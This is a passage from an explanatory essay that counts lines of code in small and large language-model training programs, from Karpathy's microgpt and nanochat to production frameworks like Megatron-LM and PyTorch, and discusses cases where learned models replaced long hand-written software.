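6. Compress it all as one file with a common tool, and report the bytes next to the lines.
7. Report the sizes of the data and the weights separately.

The most common error is to count an import as one line and ignore the library behind it. Counting the whole library is also a mistake when the program uses only a small part of it. Another error is to count weights as code, which makes a program look longer whenever the model gets bigger. The opposite error is to describe a short script that downloads a trained model as a very short AI. The script contains no learning algorithm, and its abilities come from a file that somebody else's code produced.

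## Counting the smallest programs that train a language model

Andrej Karpathy's microgpt is a convenient program to count first because the three standard Python modules it imports at the start, which handle files, mathematical functions and random numbers, do none of the learning. It has 200 lines, or 154 without comments and blank lines. An earlier version had 243 lines, and *The Illustrated MicroGPT* quotes Karpathy as saying he cut it to 200 by simplifying the code that calculates gradients.

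### Microgpt, part by part

After four lines of imports and setup, 11 lines download the list of names, shuffle it and give each character a number. Another 16 lines set the model's sizes and create the weights, each a random number close to zero. Of the 4,192 weights, 688 are in the lookup tables for letters and positions, 1,024 are in attention, 2,048 are in the network that processes each position, and 432 turn the result into 27 scores.

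The gradient code takes 38 lines. It defines a type of number that records which numbers it was calculated from and how fast it changes with each one. For a sum, both rates are 1. For a product *ab*, the rate for *a* is *b* and the rate for *b* is *a*. Every addition and multiplication in the model creates one of these records, so once the program has computed the loss, it also has the full history of the calculation. It then works backwards from the loss, multiplying the rates along each route and adding the products for routes that lead to the same weight.

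In the earlier example, *L* = *ab* + *a* with *a* = 2 and *b* = 3, the route from *L* to *a* through the product contributes 3 and the direct route contributes 1, so the gradient is 4. A programmer doesn't have to derive a formula for the whole model, and can usually change the model without changing these 38 lines. According to Karpathy, the standard deep-learning library PyTorch runs the same algorithm on whole arrays of numbers at once.

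The model itself takes 44 lines. For each token, the program looks up 16 numbers for the letter and 16 for its position, and adds the two lists to get a list *x*. Before each main step, it rescales *x* so that its values have a typical size of about 1, which keeps them from growing or shrinking as they pass through the model.

Attention multiplies the rescaled list by three grids of weights, which produces a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. The program stores the key and value of every token so that later tokens can use them. It also divides each list among four attention heads, which work separately on four numbers each. Within a head, the current token's score for token *i* (an earlier token or itself) is

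*s*<sub>i</sub> = (*q* · *k*<sub>i</sub>) / √*d*.

Here *q* · *k*<sub>i</sub> means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results, and *d* is the length of the lists, which is 4. Dividing by √*d* keeps longer lists from producing extreme scores. The program then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, and uses those shares to blend the values:

*a*<sub>i</sub> = exp(*s*<sub>i</sub>) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*s*<sub>j</sub>)

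output = Σ<sub>i</sub> *a*<sub>i</sub> *v*<sub>i</sub>.

Suppose the model is given "emm" and has to predict the next letter. It can draw on four tokens: the start marker, "e", "m" and "m". If "e" scores 2 and the others score 0, "e" gets 71% of the weight and the others get just under 10% each. The output is then mostly the value of "e", which might encode that a vowel appeared recently. Training determines what the queries, keys and values represent.

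The program joins the outputs of the four heads, multiplies them by a fourth grid of weights and adds the result to *x*. Next, the small network expands the list from 16 numbers to 64, replaces negative numbers with zero, shrinks it back to 16 and adds the result to *x*. Because each step adds to *x* instead of replacing it, gradients have a direct route back through the model, which makes it possible to train models with many layers. A final grid of weights turns *x* into the 27 scores.

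The training loop adds another 16 lines. In each of 1,000 rounds, it takes one name, runs the model on each letter, averages the losses and calculates the gradients. Adam, the method that updates the weights, takes 11 lines. For each weight, it keeps a running average of the gradient *g* and another of the gradient's square:

*m* ← 0.85*m* + 0.15*g*

*u* ← 0.99*u* + 0.01*g*².

Both averages start at zero, which makes them too low at first. In round *t*, the program corrects for this and then changes the weight *θ*:

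*M* = *m* / (1 − 0.85<sup>*t*</sup>), *U* = *u* / (1 − 0.99<sup>*t*</sup>)

*θ* ← *θ* − *η* *M* / (√*U* + 10⁻⁸).

The learning rate *η* starts at 0.01 and falls steadily towards zero. In the first round, *M* equals *g* and *U* equals *g*², so nearly every weight with a gradient moves by about 0.01, whatever the gradient's size. Later, a weight whose gradient keeps the same sign still moves by nearly *η* each round, while a weight whose gradient keeps changing sign hardly moves because *M* stays close to zero.

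The last 14 lines generate names. The program starts with the boundary marker, picks a letter at random according to the model's probabilities, feeds it back in and repeats until it picks the marker again. Before each pick, it divides the scores by 0.5, which squares the odds between any two letters. A letter that was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely, so the names are more conventional.

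Karpathy also published the program in six stages, which roughly show how many ideas it contains. The first is only a table of how often one letter follows another. The later stages add a neural network, automatic gradient calculation, attention, multiple heads and layers, and finally the Adam optimizer.

### From a hundred lines to eight thousand

Karpathy has been writing small teaching programs like this since 2015. That year's min-char-rnn had about 112 lines, according to Henry's *Microgpt.dev*. It trained a recurrent network, an older design that reads text one character at a time and keeps a running summary. Micrograd (2020) calculated gradients automatically in about 100 lines, and its README lists about 50 more for a small neural-network library.

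MinGPT trained a transformer in a few hundred lines of code using PyTorch, according to Willison in *karpathy/minGPT*. Its successor, nanoGPT, covered only pretraining. Llm.c (2024) trained GPT-2 in C, without PyTorch. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that llm.c took the equivalent of 45 minutes on eight Nvidia H100 chips to train the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million weights, to a loss of 3.28. A public speedrun was later based on this code, and Brunborg (2026) reports a time of 6.7 seconds in *N-gram hinted language modeling*.

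Nanochat, which Karpathy released in October 2025, covers every stage from raw text to a chatbot in a web browser.

| Program | Lines | What the lines cover |
|---|---|---|
| min-char-rnn, 2015 | About 112 | Training and running a recurrent network |
| micrograd, 2020 | About 150 | Gradients (about 100) and a small network library (about 50) |
| microgpt, 2026 | 200 | Training and running a transformer, gradients included |
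| minGPT | A few hundred | Training and running a transformer, using PyTorch |
| nanochat, pretraining only, 2026 | About 1,000 | Training a model to GPT-2's level, using PyTorch |
| nanochat-d24, 2026 | About 2,000 | Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
| nanochat, complete, 2025 | About 8,000 | All stages, with evaluation, tool use and a chat interface |

*Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* (Karpathy, 2026) gives the figure of 1,000 lines, which covers only the part of nanochat that produces a model as good as GPT-2. *nanochat-d24* (2026), another programmer's version, fits the three training stages into one Python file and runs on a single gaming graphics card. So most of nanochat's 8,000 lines don't define how the model learns. Even the complete program is shorter than Carmack's tens of thousands of lines, but it produces only a weak chatbot. The README of *nanochat* compares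 talking to the GPT-2-level model to talking to a kindergartener.

These programs have become much cheaper to run. When nanochat came out, beating GPT-2 by a small margin took 12 hours on eight H100s, or about $290 at a rental price of $24 an hour. By the end of January 2026, it took 3.04 hours and $73. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), calls this a 600-fold reduction from the 2019 cost of training GPT-2. By 14 March, the time had fallen to 1.65 hours, according to RepoPilot, or about $40 at the same rental price. In June, *Excited to share these preliminary results on our internal autoresearch system* (CLS, 2026) announced that an automated research system at the company Recursive had set a new best result.

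For these records, matching GPT-2 means exceeding its score of 0.2565 on CORE, a measure that combines 22 tests. Scores vary between runs of the same code. nanochat's *Leaderboard* lists seven runs of the version from early March, and three of them scored below GPT-2, although the average was slightly above it.

Spending more to run similar code produces a better model. *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998* (Vergnes, 2026) describes a program inspired by nanochat that one person wrote in the evenings. Its model, which has 3.8 billion weights, trained for 43 hours and scored 0.384 on CORE, well above GPT-2.

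### Whether everything else is just efficiency

Karpathy says that microgpt contains the full algorithm and that "everything else is just efficiency". The January nanochat run is a good test of this claim because its compute is on record. It used 4.33 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and took 10,949 seconds. Plain Python, working on one number at a time, does about a million operations a second, so the same run would take 4.33 × 10¹³ seconds, or about 1.4 million years.

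Microgpt's running time suggests that a million operations a second is somewhat low. Each prediction takes about six operations per weight, two to calculate the scores and four to calculate the gradients. With roughly 3,500 weights outside the lookup tables and some 7,000 predictions, the total is about 150 million operations, and Adam adds perhaps 60 million. Karpathy's laptop finishes in about a minute, so it performs more than three million operations a second. At that speed, the nanochat run would still take around 400,000 years.

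Rewriting the program in a faster language would greatly shorten the run, but it would still take about 137 years at ten billion operations a second, a plausible speed for good compiled code on one processor core. The eight H100s averaged about 4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, four billion times the assumed speed of plain Python.

Even with enough time, memory would be a problem, because microgpt keeps a record of every operation until it has calculated the gradients. Nanochat trains on passages of 2,048 tokens, and one passage would create about three trillion records. At only 100 bytes each, they would fill more than 300 terabytes. Production software stores far less, because it keeps one record for an operation on a whole array.

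Still, microgpt's algorithm could probably reach GPT-2's level, since it is nearly the algorithm OpenAI used. Karpathy followed GPT-2's design with a few simplifications, such as a simpler method of rescaling. Someone with unlimited time and memory should get a similar model by enlarging microgpt's model, changing the settings and replacing the names with GPT-2's training text. There is no equivalent evidence that the same design would reach the level of today's best models, however long it ran.

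The word "efficiency" also covers different kinds of changes. FlashAttention, which nanochat uses, calculates the same attention formula while moving less data in and out of memory. This makes training faster without changing what the model learns, apart from rounding. Nanochat also replaces Adam with Muon for most of the weights and adds learned values to the attention step in alternate layers. These two changes alter the calculation so that the model learns more from the same compute. They are therefore core code, even though their purpose is to save money.

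Lower precision falls between the two. nanochat switched most of its multiplications to 8-bit numbers in February 2026, which made each training step slightly worse but a lot faster. This and a change in model size cut the total time by about 4%.

Settings are hard to classify as efficiency. Karpathy had set nanochat's batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update, to half a million tokens for a 12-layer model, but a 26-layer model did better with a million. Changing that number takes a few keystrokes, but finding the right value required experiments on the larger model.

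Efficiency code is therefore needed only because time and memory are limited. Without those limits, a couple of hundred lines would probably be enough to train a model to GPT-2's level. Karpathy's program for doing this in three hours on eight chips has about a thousand lines, plus the parts of PyTorch and the underlying software that it uses.

### What a frontier model adds

The most capable current models, often called frontier models, also depend on things that microgpt lacks and nanochat has only in miniature.

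One is large-scale data preparation, which adds data and engineering but hardly any core code. Microgpt reads its names from a file in a single line. Developers of large models collect trillions of tokens, remove duplicates, filter out poor text and decide how much to take from each subject. A line count can easily leave out this work. Nanochat includes code to download ClimbMix, a dataset from Nvidia, but not the code Nvidia used to make it. Karpathy had tried several other datasets in place of his original one, and all gave worse results.

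Reinforcement learning does add core code, though not much. The method in *nanochat-d24*, GRPO, has the model write several answers to each maths problem, and a checker gives each answer a score *r*. In its simplest form, the loss for one answer is

loss = −(*r* − average *r* for that problem) × ln *p*(answer).

The pretraining loss for a piece of text is −ln *p*(text), so the main addition is the multiplier in brackets. It is positive for answers that score above average, which training makes more likely, and negative for answers that score below average, which training makes less likely. After 300 steps of this training, *nanochat-d24* improved from 10.2% to 16.5% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A frontier model needs far more than school maths, so developers mostly add training environments, along with the engineering to generate and score huge numbers of attempts.

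Tool use requires even less new core code. In nanochat, when the model writes Python between two special markers, the surrounding program runs it and inserts the result into the text as ordinary tokens, and the model continues from there. The model has to learn from example conversations or training environments when a tool would help and how to use the result. The rest is engineering, such as preventing the model's code from damaging anything.

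Long context, the ability to work with a lot of text at once, depends on settings, code and data. Microgpt can handle 16 tokens, while some frontier models accept a million. Raising the limit in microgpt means changing one number, but its table of positions needs a trained row for every position, so the model would do badly beyond the lengths it saw in training. Nanochat replaces the table with a small piece of core code that rotates the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so that attention scores reflect the distance between tokens. The model also needs long documents to learn from.

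The engineering is the larger burden, because full attention compares each token with every earlier one. A passage of 2,048 tokens requires about two million comparisons per head in each layer, and a million tokens would require about 500 billion. Nanochat reduces the work by limiting three of every four layers to the most recent 1,024 tokens. At a million tokens, developers generally have to divide a passage among many chips, which requires code that a program running on a laptop doesn't include.

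## Counting the code that trains large models in production

A model with hundreds of billions of weights is too big for the memory of any one chip, and a single chip would take far too long to train it anyway. Companies therefore use training frameworks, which divide the work among hundreds or thousands of chips. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *TorchTitan*, counted the lines in three of them. Meta's TorchTitan has about 7,000 lines in its core codebase, while Nvidia's Megatron-LM has 93,000 and Microsoft's DeepSpeed has 94,000. Adding utilities brings the totals to 9,000, 269,000 and 194,000. (These core codebases contain a lot of code that only adds speed, so they are much broader than core code in the sense used so far.)

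TorchTitan is so short partly because it relies on PyTorch for much of what it does. The TorchTitan team extended PyTorch's functions for splitting a model across chips, and TorchTitan calls those functions. Megatron-LM has its own code for this, and DeepSpeed relies on Megatron-LM for some of it. Megatron-LM also supported a few designs that TorchTitan still lacked, such as mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only part of the network. The 7,000-line count comes from TorchTitan's developers, who offer it as a sign of good design. A count of all the code needed for the job would also include some of PyTorch.

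### PyTorch and the software beneath it

An automated count, *pytorch / pytorch*, gives PyTorch 1,190,840 lines of main code and 476,501 lines of tests. Other counts differ because they include different things. *Source lines of code*, published by the makers of OpenNN, a competing library, counts 920,576 lines, leaving out Python, comments and blank lines. The same method gives 1,792,182 lines for Google's TensorFlow. Factory, a software vendor, gives rounded figures for PyTorch that add up to about 1.87 million lines, which probably include the tests.

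No training run uses all of this code. PyTorch supports many kinds of hardware and model, and a language model needs only some of its operations. The VibeTensor system gives a rough idea of how much smaller a replacement could be. *VibeTensor* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents at Nvidia wrote the system in about two months. It calculates gradients, manages the chips' memory and has trained three small models, including a miniature GPT. Excluding tests, it has about 148,000 lines, an eighth of PyTorch's main code. About 56,000 of those lines are kernels, the routines that do the arithmetic on the chip.

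VibeTensor still depends on Nvidia's software, as PyTorch does when it runs on Nvidia chips. That software includes compilers that turn kernels into chip instructions and a library called NCCL that moves data between chips. Nvidia keeps the source code of some of its libraries private, so nobody outside the company can count the whole training stack. The Linux kernel, which Menezes wanted to include, adds tens of millions of lines, most of them drivers for hardware that a training cluster doesn't have.

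| Software | Lines | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| TorchTitan | 7,000 (9,000 with utilities) | Training framework that uses PyTorch's splitting code |
| Megatron-LM | 93,000 (269,000 with utilities) | Training framework with its own splitting code |
| DeepSpeed | 94,000 (194,000 with utilities) | Training framework that relies partly on Megatron-LM |
| VibeTensor | 148,000 | Small PyTorch-style library with kernels, without tests |
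| PyTorch | 1.19 million | Main code, without tests |

### Dividing the work among chips

*MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin et al., 2024) describes a system that ByteDance built on top of Megatron-LM. In one test, the system trained a model with 175 billion weights on 12,288 chips. At 16 bits each, the weights alone take 350 gigabytes. MegaScale spreads each copy of the model over 64 chips, so each chip holds about 5.5 gigabytes of weights and has room for the gradients, the optimizer's running averages and intermediate results. The full cluster holds 192 copies.

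Having several copies work on different text is called data parallelism. Each training step in the test used 6,144 passages, so each copy processed 32. The copies then average their gradients, which keeps them identical. If one copy calculates a gradient of 4 for some weight and another calculates 2, both use 3. But each copy doesn't have to store everything. In MegaScale, each copy keeps only its share of the optimizer's averages, updates the corresponding weights and sends the results to the others. TorchTitan normally splits up the weights as well, and collects each layer's weights just before that layer runs.

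Tensor parallelism divides the calculation inside a layer among chips. In microgpt's small network, for example, two chips could each store half the weights and calculate 32 of the 64 intermediate numbers. Each chip would then turn its 32 numbers into 16 partial results, and adding the two sets would give the same answer as one chip doing everything. MegaScale divides each layer among eight chips this way, so each chip handles 16 of the layer's 128 attention heads. The chips must exchange results within every layer, so they normally sit in the same machine, where connections are fastest. Liang and colleagues got 12.59% more throughput on 256 chips by breaking the multiplications into pieces, so chips could send one piece while calculating the next.

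Pipeline parallelism gives different layers to different chips. The ByteDance model has 96 layers, which MegaScale divides among eight groups of chips, 12 layers to a group. A passage goes through the groups in order, and the gradients come back in the opposite order. With only one passage, seven groups would be idle at any moment, so the framework sends in the next passage as soon as the first group is free. Some idle time remains at the beginning and end of each step. As a fraction of the working time, it is

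(*p* − 1) / (*vm*),

where *p* is the number of groups, *m* is the number of batches that go through separately, and *v* is the number of separate blocks of layers that each group holds. If the 32 passages go through one at a time and each group holds a single block of 12 layers, the idle time is 7/32, or 22% of the working time. MegaScale instead gives each group six blocks of two layers from different parts of the model. A passage visits every group six times, but each visit is short, so the later groups get their first work much sooner. The idle time falls to 3.6%, at the price of more transfers between groups. Liang and colleagues measured the benefit of this kind of schedule on Llama 3.1, Meta's family of language models. Training the 405-billion-weight version on 512 chips became 30% faster.

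Context parallelism splits a single long passage across chips. Liang and colleagues trained the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 on passages of 262,144 tokens by giving each of eight chips 32,768 tokens. Each token must attend to all the earlier ones, so the chips pass their keys and values around in a ring. If each chip held one consecutive piece, the last would make about 15 times as many comparisons as the first, because more text comes before its tokens, so the software distributes the tokens to even out the work. Throughput still dropped from 3,890 tokens per second per chip on passages of 32,768 tokens to 548 on the longest ones, largely because each token had far more text to attend to.

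All this communication takes time. Nvidia's *Megatron-LM and Megatron Core* gives results for a model the size of GPT-3 on 96 to 4,608 H100 chips, with the same amount of text in each training step. Utilization, the share of the chips' theoretical maximum speed that goes into the model's calculations, fell from 47% to 42% as chips were added. So 48 times as many chips trained the model about 43 times as fast.

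### Faster arithmetic and less memory

A framework can also speed up the work on each chip, for example by compiling the model. If PyTorch runs operations one at a time, it may write an array of numbers to memory after each operation and read it back for the next. A compiler can combine several operations so that the intermediate numbers stay in the chip's fast memory. TorchTitan compiles a single transformer layer and reuses the result for the others, since they all have the same structure.

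Another method is to use shorter numbers. An 8-bit number has only 256 possible values, so the software first rescales each array to fit the range of those values and stores the scale factor. It uses 8 bits only for the large multiplications. Most other calculations use 16 bits by default, and chips add up gradients in 32 bits because rounding could otherwise erase many small contributions.

On 128 chips, compiling the 8-billion-weight Llama raised throughput from 5,645 to 6,482 tokens per second per chip. Adding 8-bit arithmetic raised it to 9,319, which is 65% above the starting point. On eight chips, the combined gain was 50%.

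Memory often limits the size of a run before speed does. To save memory, TorchTitan can discard many of the intermediate results needed for the gradients and recalculate them later, which adds arithmetic. The user can choose to keep the results that take a lot of arithmetic to recalculate, such as those of large multiplications, and discard those that take little.

### Keeping a long run alive

With more than 10,000 chips, something breaks at least every day or so. Jiang and colleagues report more than 100 restarts during one run of several weeks. A single failed chip can stop all the others, because they wait for its results.

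MegaScale regularly saves the weights and optimizer averages, so that a restart loses only a little progress. Writing them directly to permanent storage is slow and would hold up training. MegaScale therefore copies the data from each chip to its machine's ordinary memory, which takes a few seconds, and training continues while another process moves the copy to permanent storage.

Each machine also sends regular status messages. If the messages stop or report an error, the system halts the run, tests the machines, replaces any that fail and restarts from the last saved state. The system handled more than 90% of faults automatically. Finding a fault and running the tests took less than ten minutes on average, and the run could catch up to where it had been within 15 minutes. Productive training still took up more than 90% of the total time.

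Slow machines are harder to find than broken ones. A few of ByteDance's machines took about 10% longer than the rest to do the same calculations, which delayed all the others. *MegatronApp* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2025) explains how to tell the machine at fault from those waiting for it. The machine at fault should be the slowest in every group it belongs to.

Software that works well on a few chips can also cause problems on thousands. ByteDance initially needed 1,047 seconds to set up communication among 2,048 chips. It cut this to under five seconds by replacing one component and removing most of the points where every process waited for all the others. The engineers also traced a gradual slowdown over thousands of training steps partly to Python's automatic clearing of unused memory, which happened at different times on different machines. This work doesn't change what the model is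 supposed to learn, and a programmer training a small model on one chip would never need it.

### Reinforcement learning and serving

In reinforcement learning, a model trains on answers it generates, so the training system needs most of the software that serves a finished model to users. The system sends problems to chips that generate answers, runs any tools or tests in isolated environments, and passes the scored answers to the chips that update the weights. It then copies the new weights back to the chips that generate answers. Nvidia keeps code for reinforcement learning and for running models in the same repository as Megatron-LM.

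Some of the engineering here affects learning. Suppose most answers take two minutes to generate and a few take twenty. If the software waits for the slow answers, many chips sit idle. If it trains on the others first, the slow answers will come from an older version of the model than the one they are used to train. The loss may then need a correction for the difference, and that correction counts as core code.

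Engineering Leadership's *How OpenAI Optimized AI Agents For Scale* explains that a 100-token response usually requires about 100 passes through the model. Serving software therefore includes ways to reduce that number. In speculative decoding, a smaller model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass and keeps the ones it accepts. With a suitable acceptance rule, this doesn't change the probabilities of different responses.

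ByteByteGo's *How ChatGPT Optimizes its Agent Loop* describes two more layers above the one that runs the model. The API layer receives requests, converts only the new part of a conversation into tokens, and runs safety checks. The harness manages the model's tools and the text the model receives, and keeps the beginning of that text unchanged so the system can reuse earlier calculations. These layers mostly save money and time, but a harness can also change what a model achieves, as GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

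### Which code changes what the model learns

TorchTitan's design suggests that code for speed is largely separable from code for learning. Its developers keep the model definition apart from the code that splits the model across chips, so they could add tensor and context parallelism without editing the definition. The same definition of Llama therefore works on eight chips or 512. This separation supports Carmack's decision to leave frameworks out of his estimate.

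Like nanochat, though, MegaScale gets some of its speed by changing the algorithm. Jiang and colleagues trained the 175-billion-weight model on 256 chips and added their improvements one by one. Utilization rose 17.6 percentage points, from 47.7% to 65.3%. Pure engineering, such as faster kernels and overlapping communication with calculation, accounts for 9.0 of those points. The other 8.6 come from three changes to what the chips calculate.

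The biggest of the three, worth 4.6 points, was to run attention and the small network in each layer side by side instead of one after the other. Leaving out the rescaling steps, a standard layer turns *x* into *y* as follows:

*a* = *x* + attention(*x*)

*y* = *a* + network(*a*).

The parallel version is

*y* = *x* + attention(*x*) + network(*x*).

A programmer could make this change to microgpt by editing a few lines. Limiting attention to nearby tokens added another point. The remaining 3.0 came from replacing Adam with LAMB, an optimizer that let each step use three times as much text. In separate tests on a model with 13 billion weights, these changes left the loss about the same, although the weights would have been different.

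| Purpose | Examples | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Changes what is learned | Model definition, loss, optimizer, parallel layers | 8.6 of MegaScale's 17.6 points on 256 chips |
| Changes speed, apart from rounding | Splitting work among chips, compilation, faster kernels | 9.0 of the 17.6 points |
| Keeps the run alive | Saved states, status messages, tests for faulty machines | Productive training for over 90% of the run |

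Eight-bit arithmetic falls between the first two rows, as it did in nanochat, but the long parts of the stack are mostly in the lower two rows. A new learning algorithm could use those parts unchanged if it also consisted mainly of large multiplications and gradients. Chollet's search for symbolic programs might need very different software to run fast, and its developers would have to write much of it.

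### Lines of code and labour

A million lines of code used to be good evidence that many people had worked for years. Ecosyste.ms lists 6,318 contributors to PyTorch, 1,352 of them active in the past year, though a few are automated accounts. AI now writes most of the code at leading laboratories, so a program's length is weaker evidence of how much human work went into it. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, notes that Anthropic reported an eightfold rise in merged lines of code with its Mythos model, but considers such figures hard to convert into research productivity.

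VibeTensor shows how little human effort it now takes to produce a lot of code. AI agents wrote about 200,000 lines, including tests, in two months. People set the goals and priorities but did not review individual changes, and the agents ran the tests themselves. But Xu and colleagues describe a "Frankenstein" effect, in which parts that work correctly on their own form a slow system when combined. One of VibeTensor's attention kernels was 54% faster than PyTorch's on the forward pass in a setup like nanochat's, but ran at only two-thirds of PyTorch's speed on another common workload. Some bugs appeared only after many training steps, including one caused by reusing memory without clearing it first.

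According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that from August to mid-October, the company's own agents succeeded without human help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. Success on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and success on tasks that would take four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they gave the agents, so better models may not account for the whole increase.

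Agents may still be good at some parts of serving code, despite their low overall rate on it. Engineering Leadership reports, from conversations with OpenAI staff, that an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol optimized the company's production kernels without human help and that the changes cut serving costs by 20%. A kernel has a known correct output and a running time that a computer can measure quickly, so an agent can try many versions and keep the best. Other serving software is harder to test because it has to work with many systems under changing demand. That may explain part of the gap, although the 25% figure is an average over tasks of unknown difficulty.

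The length of the training stack is therefore a smaller obstacle than it looks for someone with a new learning algorithm. PyTorch, Megatron-LM and TorchTitan are free to use, and agents can write much of what is missing. Testing at full scale is harder to replace. ByteDance's training jobs started slowly and gradually lost speed, but these problems became serious only when thousands of chips ran together. A team without that many chips could not easily have found the causes, even if it could write code quickly.

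## Cases where learning replaced long hand-written programs

The programs counted so far contain almost no knowledge of any subject. Microgpt has no list of vowels, and Megatron-LM has no rules of grammar. Older AI programs were full of such knowledge. The best-known account of why it disappeared is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by Richard Sutton, Carmack's former partner at Keen Technologies. It argues that general methods that can use more compute keep beating methods built on human knowledge, "and by a large margin".

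Sutton's explanation is that compute keeps getting cheaper. Over a project of two or three years, the amount available looks fixed, so researchers improve their programs by adding what they know about the subject. But if the price halves every two years, the same money buys 32 times as much compute after ten years, and a method that can use all of it overtakes the others. Sutton names search, which tries out many possibilities, and learning as two such kinds of method. He accepts that a program could combine human knowledge with heavy computation. In practice, he thinks, working on one takes time from the other, and the added knowledge complicates a program in ways that make it harder to scale.

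He draws his examples from four fields. In chess, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 won by searching very deeply on special hardware, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go followed the same course 20 years later, except that learning through self-play mattered more. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical models that did far more computation beat programs that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Deep learning later replaced much of the human knowledge that remained in speech recognition programs.

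Sutton's fourth field is computer vision, where early programs looked for edges, cylinders or other features that people had chosen. The ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories, shows how much accuracy improved when learning replaced hand-designed features. Dean (2019), in *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture*, gives the winners' error rates, counting an error when the right category was not among a program's five guesses. The winners in 2010 and 2011 used hand-designed features and had error rates above 25%. A neural network cut the rate to 16% in 2012, and by 2017 it was 2.3%, less than half the rate of a person who had practised for about 20 hours.

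The second conclusion of Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" is that the contents of minds are "irredeemably complex", so people should build into AI only the methods that can find and capture that complexity. If he is right, a program needn't get longer as it learns about more things, though the essay doesn't mention lines of code.

### Google Translate

The most famous before-and-after count comes from Jack Clark (2017), in *Google shrinks language translation code from 500,000 to 500 lines with AI*. The count is third-hand, since Jeff Dean of Google gave the figures in a talk, someone in the audience shared them, and Clark put them in his newsletter. Ré's Stanford slides, *Theory & Systems for Weak Supervision*, present the figures as a thousandfold gain in productivity and cite only the newsletter.

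Open-source software allows a better check. *OpenNMT* (2017) describes a complete neural translation system of roughly 4,000 lines, compared with more than 100,000 for Moses, an older statistical system. *OpenNMT* (2018) lists three versions, of under 4,000, around 7,000 and roughly 16,000 lines. The longest is the original, which had gained more features. Moses is therefore roughly 6 to 25 times as long as the neural systems, but these counts leave out the deep-learning frameworks the neural systems run on.

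Google's old translation system was already partly learned from data, not a set of hand-written grammar rules. Dean (2026) recalls that the 2006 version included a language model, trained on trillions of words, that predicted each word from the previous four. Schuster (2017) writes in *Moving to Neural Machine Translation at Google* that the old system had many separate pieces, which engineers tuned somewhat independently, while the new one learned the whole task from example translations. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports that the new system made about 60% fewer errors than the old one on several popular language pairs.

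The 500-line count excludes nearly everything the network ran on. Clark warned that the new system probably relied on Google's billions of lines of supporting code. TensorFlow alone has about 1.8 million lines. Schuster says training took about a week on roughly 100 graphics chips and used some 300 million pairs of sentences.

It is also unclear whether the 500 lines include the corrections that made the network usable. A translation's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, so longer translations tend to score lower. If every word has a probability of 0.8, a five-word translation scores 0.33 and a ten-word one 0.11, even if the longer one is right. Google's engineers adjusted the score for length and added a penalty for leaving out parts of the original. In their paper, they call details like these essential on real data. These corrections take only a few lines of code,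 but somebody had to discover that the system needed them.

Google's next step is better evidence about code length than the disputed count. To make one model handle several languages, the engineers added a token to the start of each sentence naming the target language. They didn't otherwise change the architecture. In one test, a model trained on English to Spanish and Portuguese to English scored within a point of two separate models on the usual scale of translation quality. It could also translate Portuguese into Spanish, although it had seen no examples of that. Google Translate covers more than 10,000 language pairs, and a program with separate rules for each would be enormous.

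### Tesla's driving software

Elon Musk said while demonstrating version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software in August 2023 that version 11 had more than 300,000 lines of C++ and that version 12 had "basically none of that", according to InsideEVs' *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive*. The deleted lines belonged to the control code, which had explicit instructions for things like roundabouts. When the car slowed for speed bumps, Musk said that no line of code made it do this and that it had learned to from video, as Tesla Oracle (2023) reports.

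Tesla doesn't publish this code, so outsiders can't check Musk's number. "Basically none" refers to the old control code and leaves out the program that trains the network, the tools for preparing video and any other software the car needs. Musk did mention the data and said the training hardware cost millions of dollars. In *Tesla's New FSD Beta Is a Make-or-Break Bet on AI*, Chen quotes a description of version 12 as one network trained on millions of video clips.

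The replacement also took longer than the demonstration suggested. Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla moved city driving to the new approach first and stopped using hand-written commands on highways only at the end of September 2024. The article also cites a tracking site's figures for city driving, in which the newest software went about 40 miles between critical interventions by the driver, up from 21. The task was therefore unfinished before and after the change, and neither code count measures how much code it takes to drive without supervision.

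### Chess engines

A chess engine searches through possible moves and judges the positions they lead to. The program that beat Kasparov still used chess knowledge to judge positions, so Sutton's chess example shows the value of search but not yet of learning. Stockfish, a free engine among the strongest in the world, kept a hand-written evaluation for much longer. This evaluation awarded points for material, king safety and other features that human players care about.

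In August 2020 the developers added a small neural network that judged fairly balanced positions, and left the rest to the old code. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Stockfish NNUE* puts the gain at around 100 Elo, the unit of chess ratings. For a rating difference *D*, the stronger side's expected share of the points is

1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*D*/400</sup>),

so 100 Elo means winning 64% of the points against the earlier version. With version 16.1, Stockfish's developers removed the hand-written evaluation altogether. That release was up to 27 Elo stronger than the one before, though it had other improvements too.

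The developers don't say how many lines they deleted, so this case shows that learning reduced the hand-written code but not by how much. People still write the search in ordinary C++. The code that trains the network is a separate project. For version 18, the Stockfish team trained the network on more than 100 billion positions that another engine, Leela Chess Zero, had already evaluated. Much of what replaced the hand-written rules therefore came from the training of another program, which learned to play by AlphaZero's method.

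### The dataset as source code

Two years before Sutton's essay, Karpathy described the same change from a programmer's point of view in *Software 2.0* (2017). In ordinary software, people write source code and a compiler turns it into a program the machine can run. Karpathy argued that in a neural network, the weights are the program, the dataset and architecture are the source code, and training is the compiler. If the network makes a mistake in a rare situation, the developers add labelled examples of that situation and train it again.

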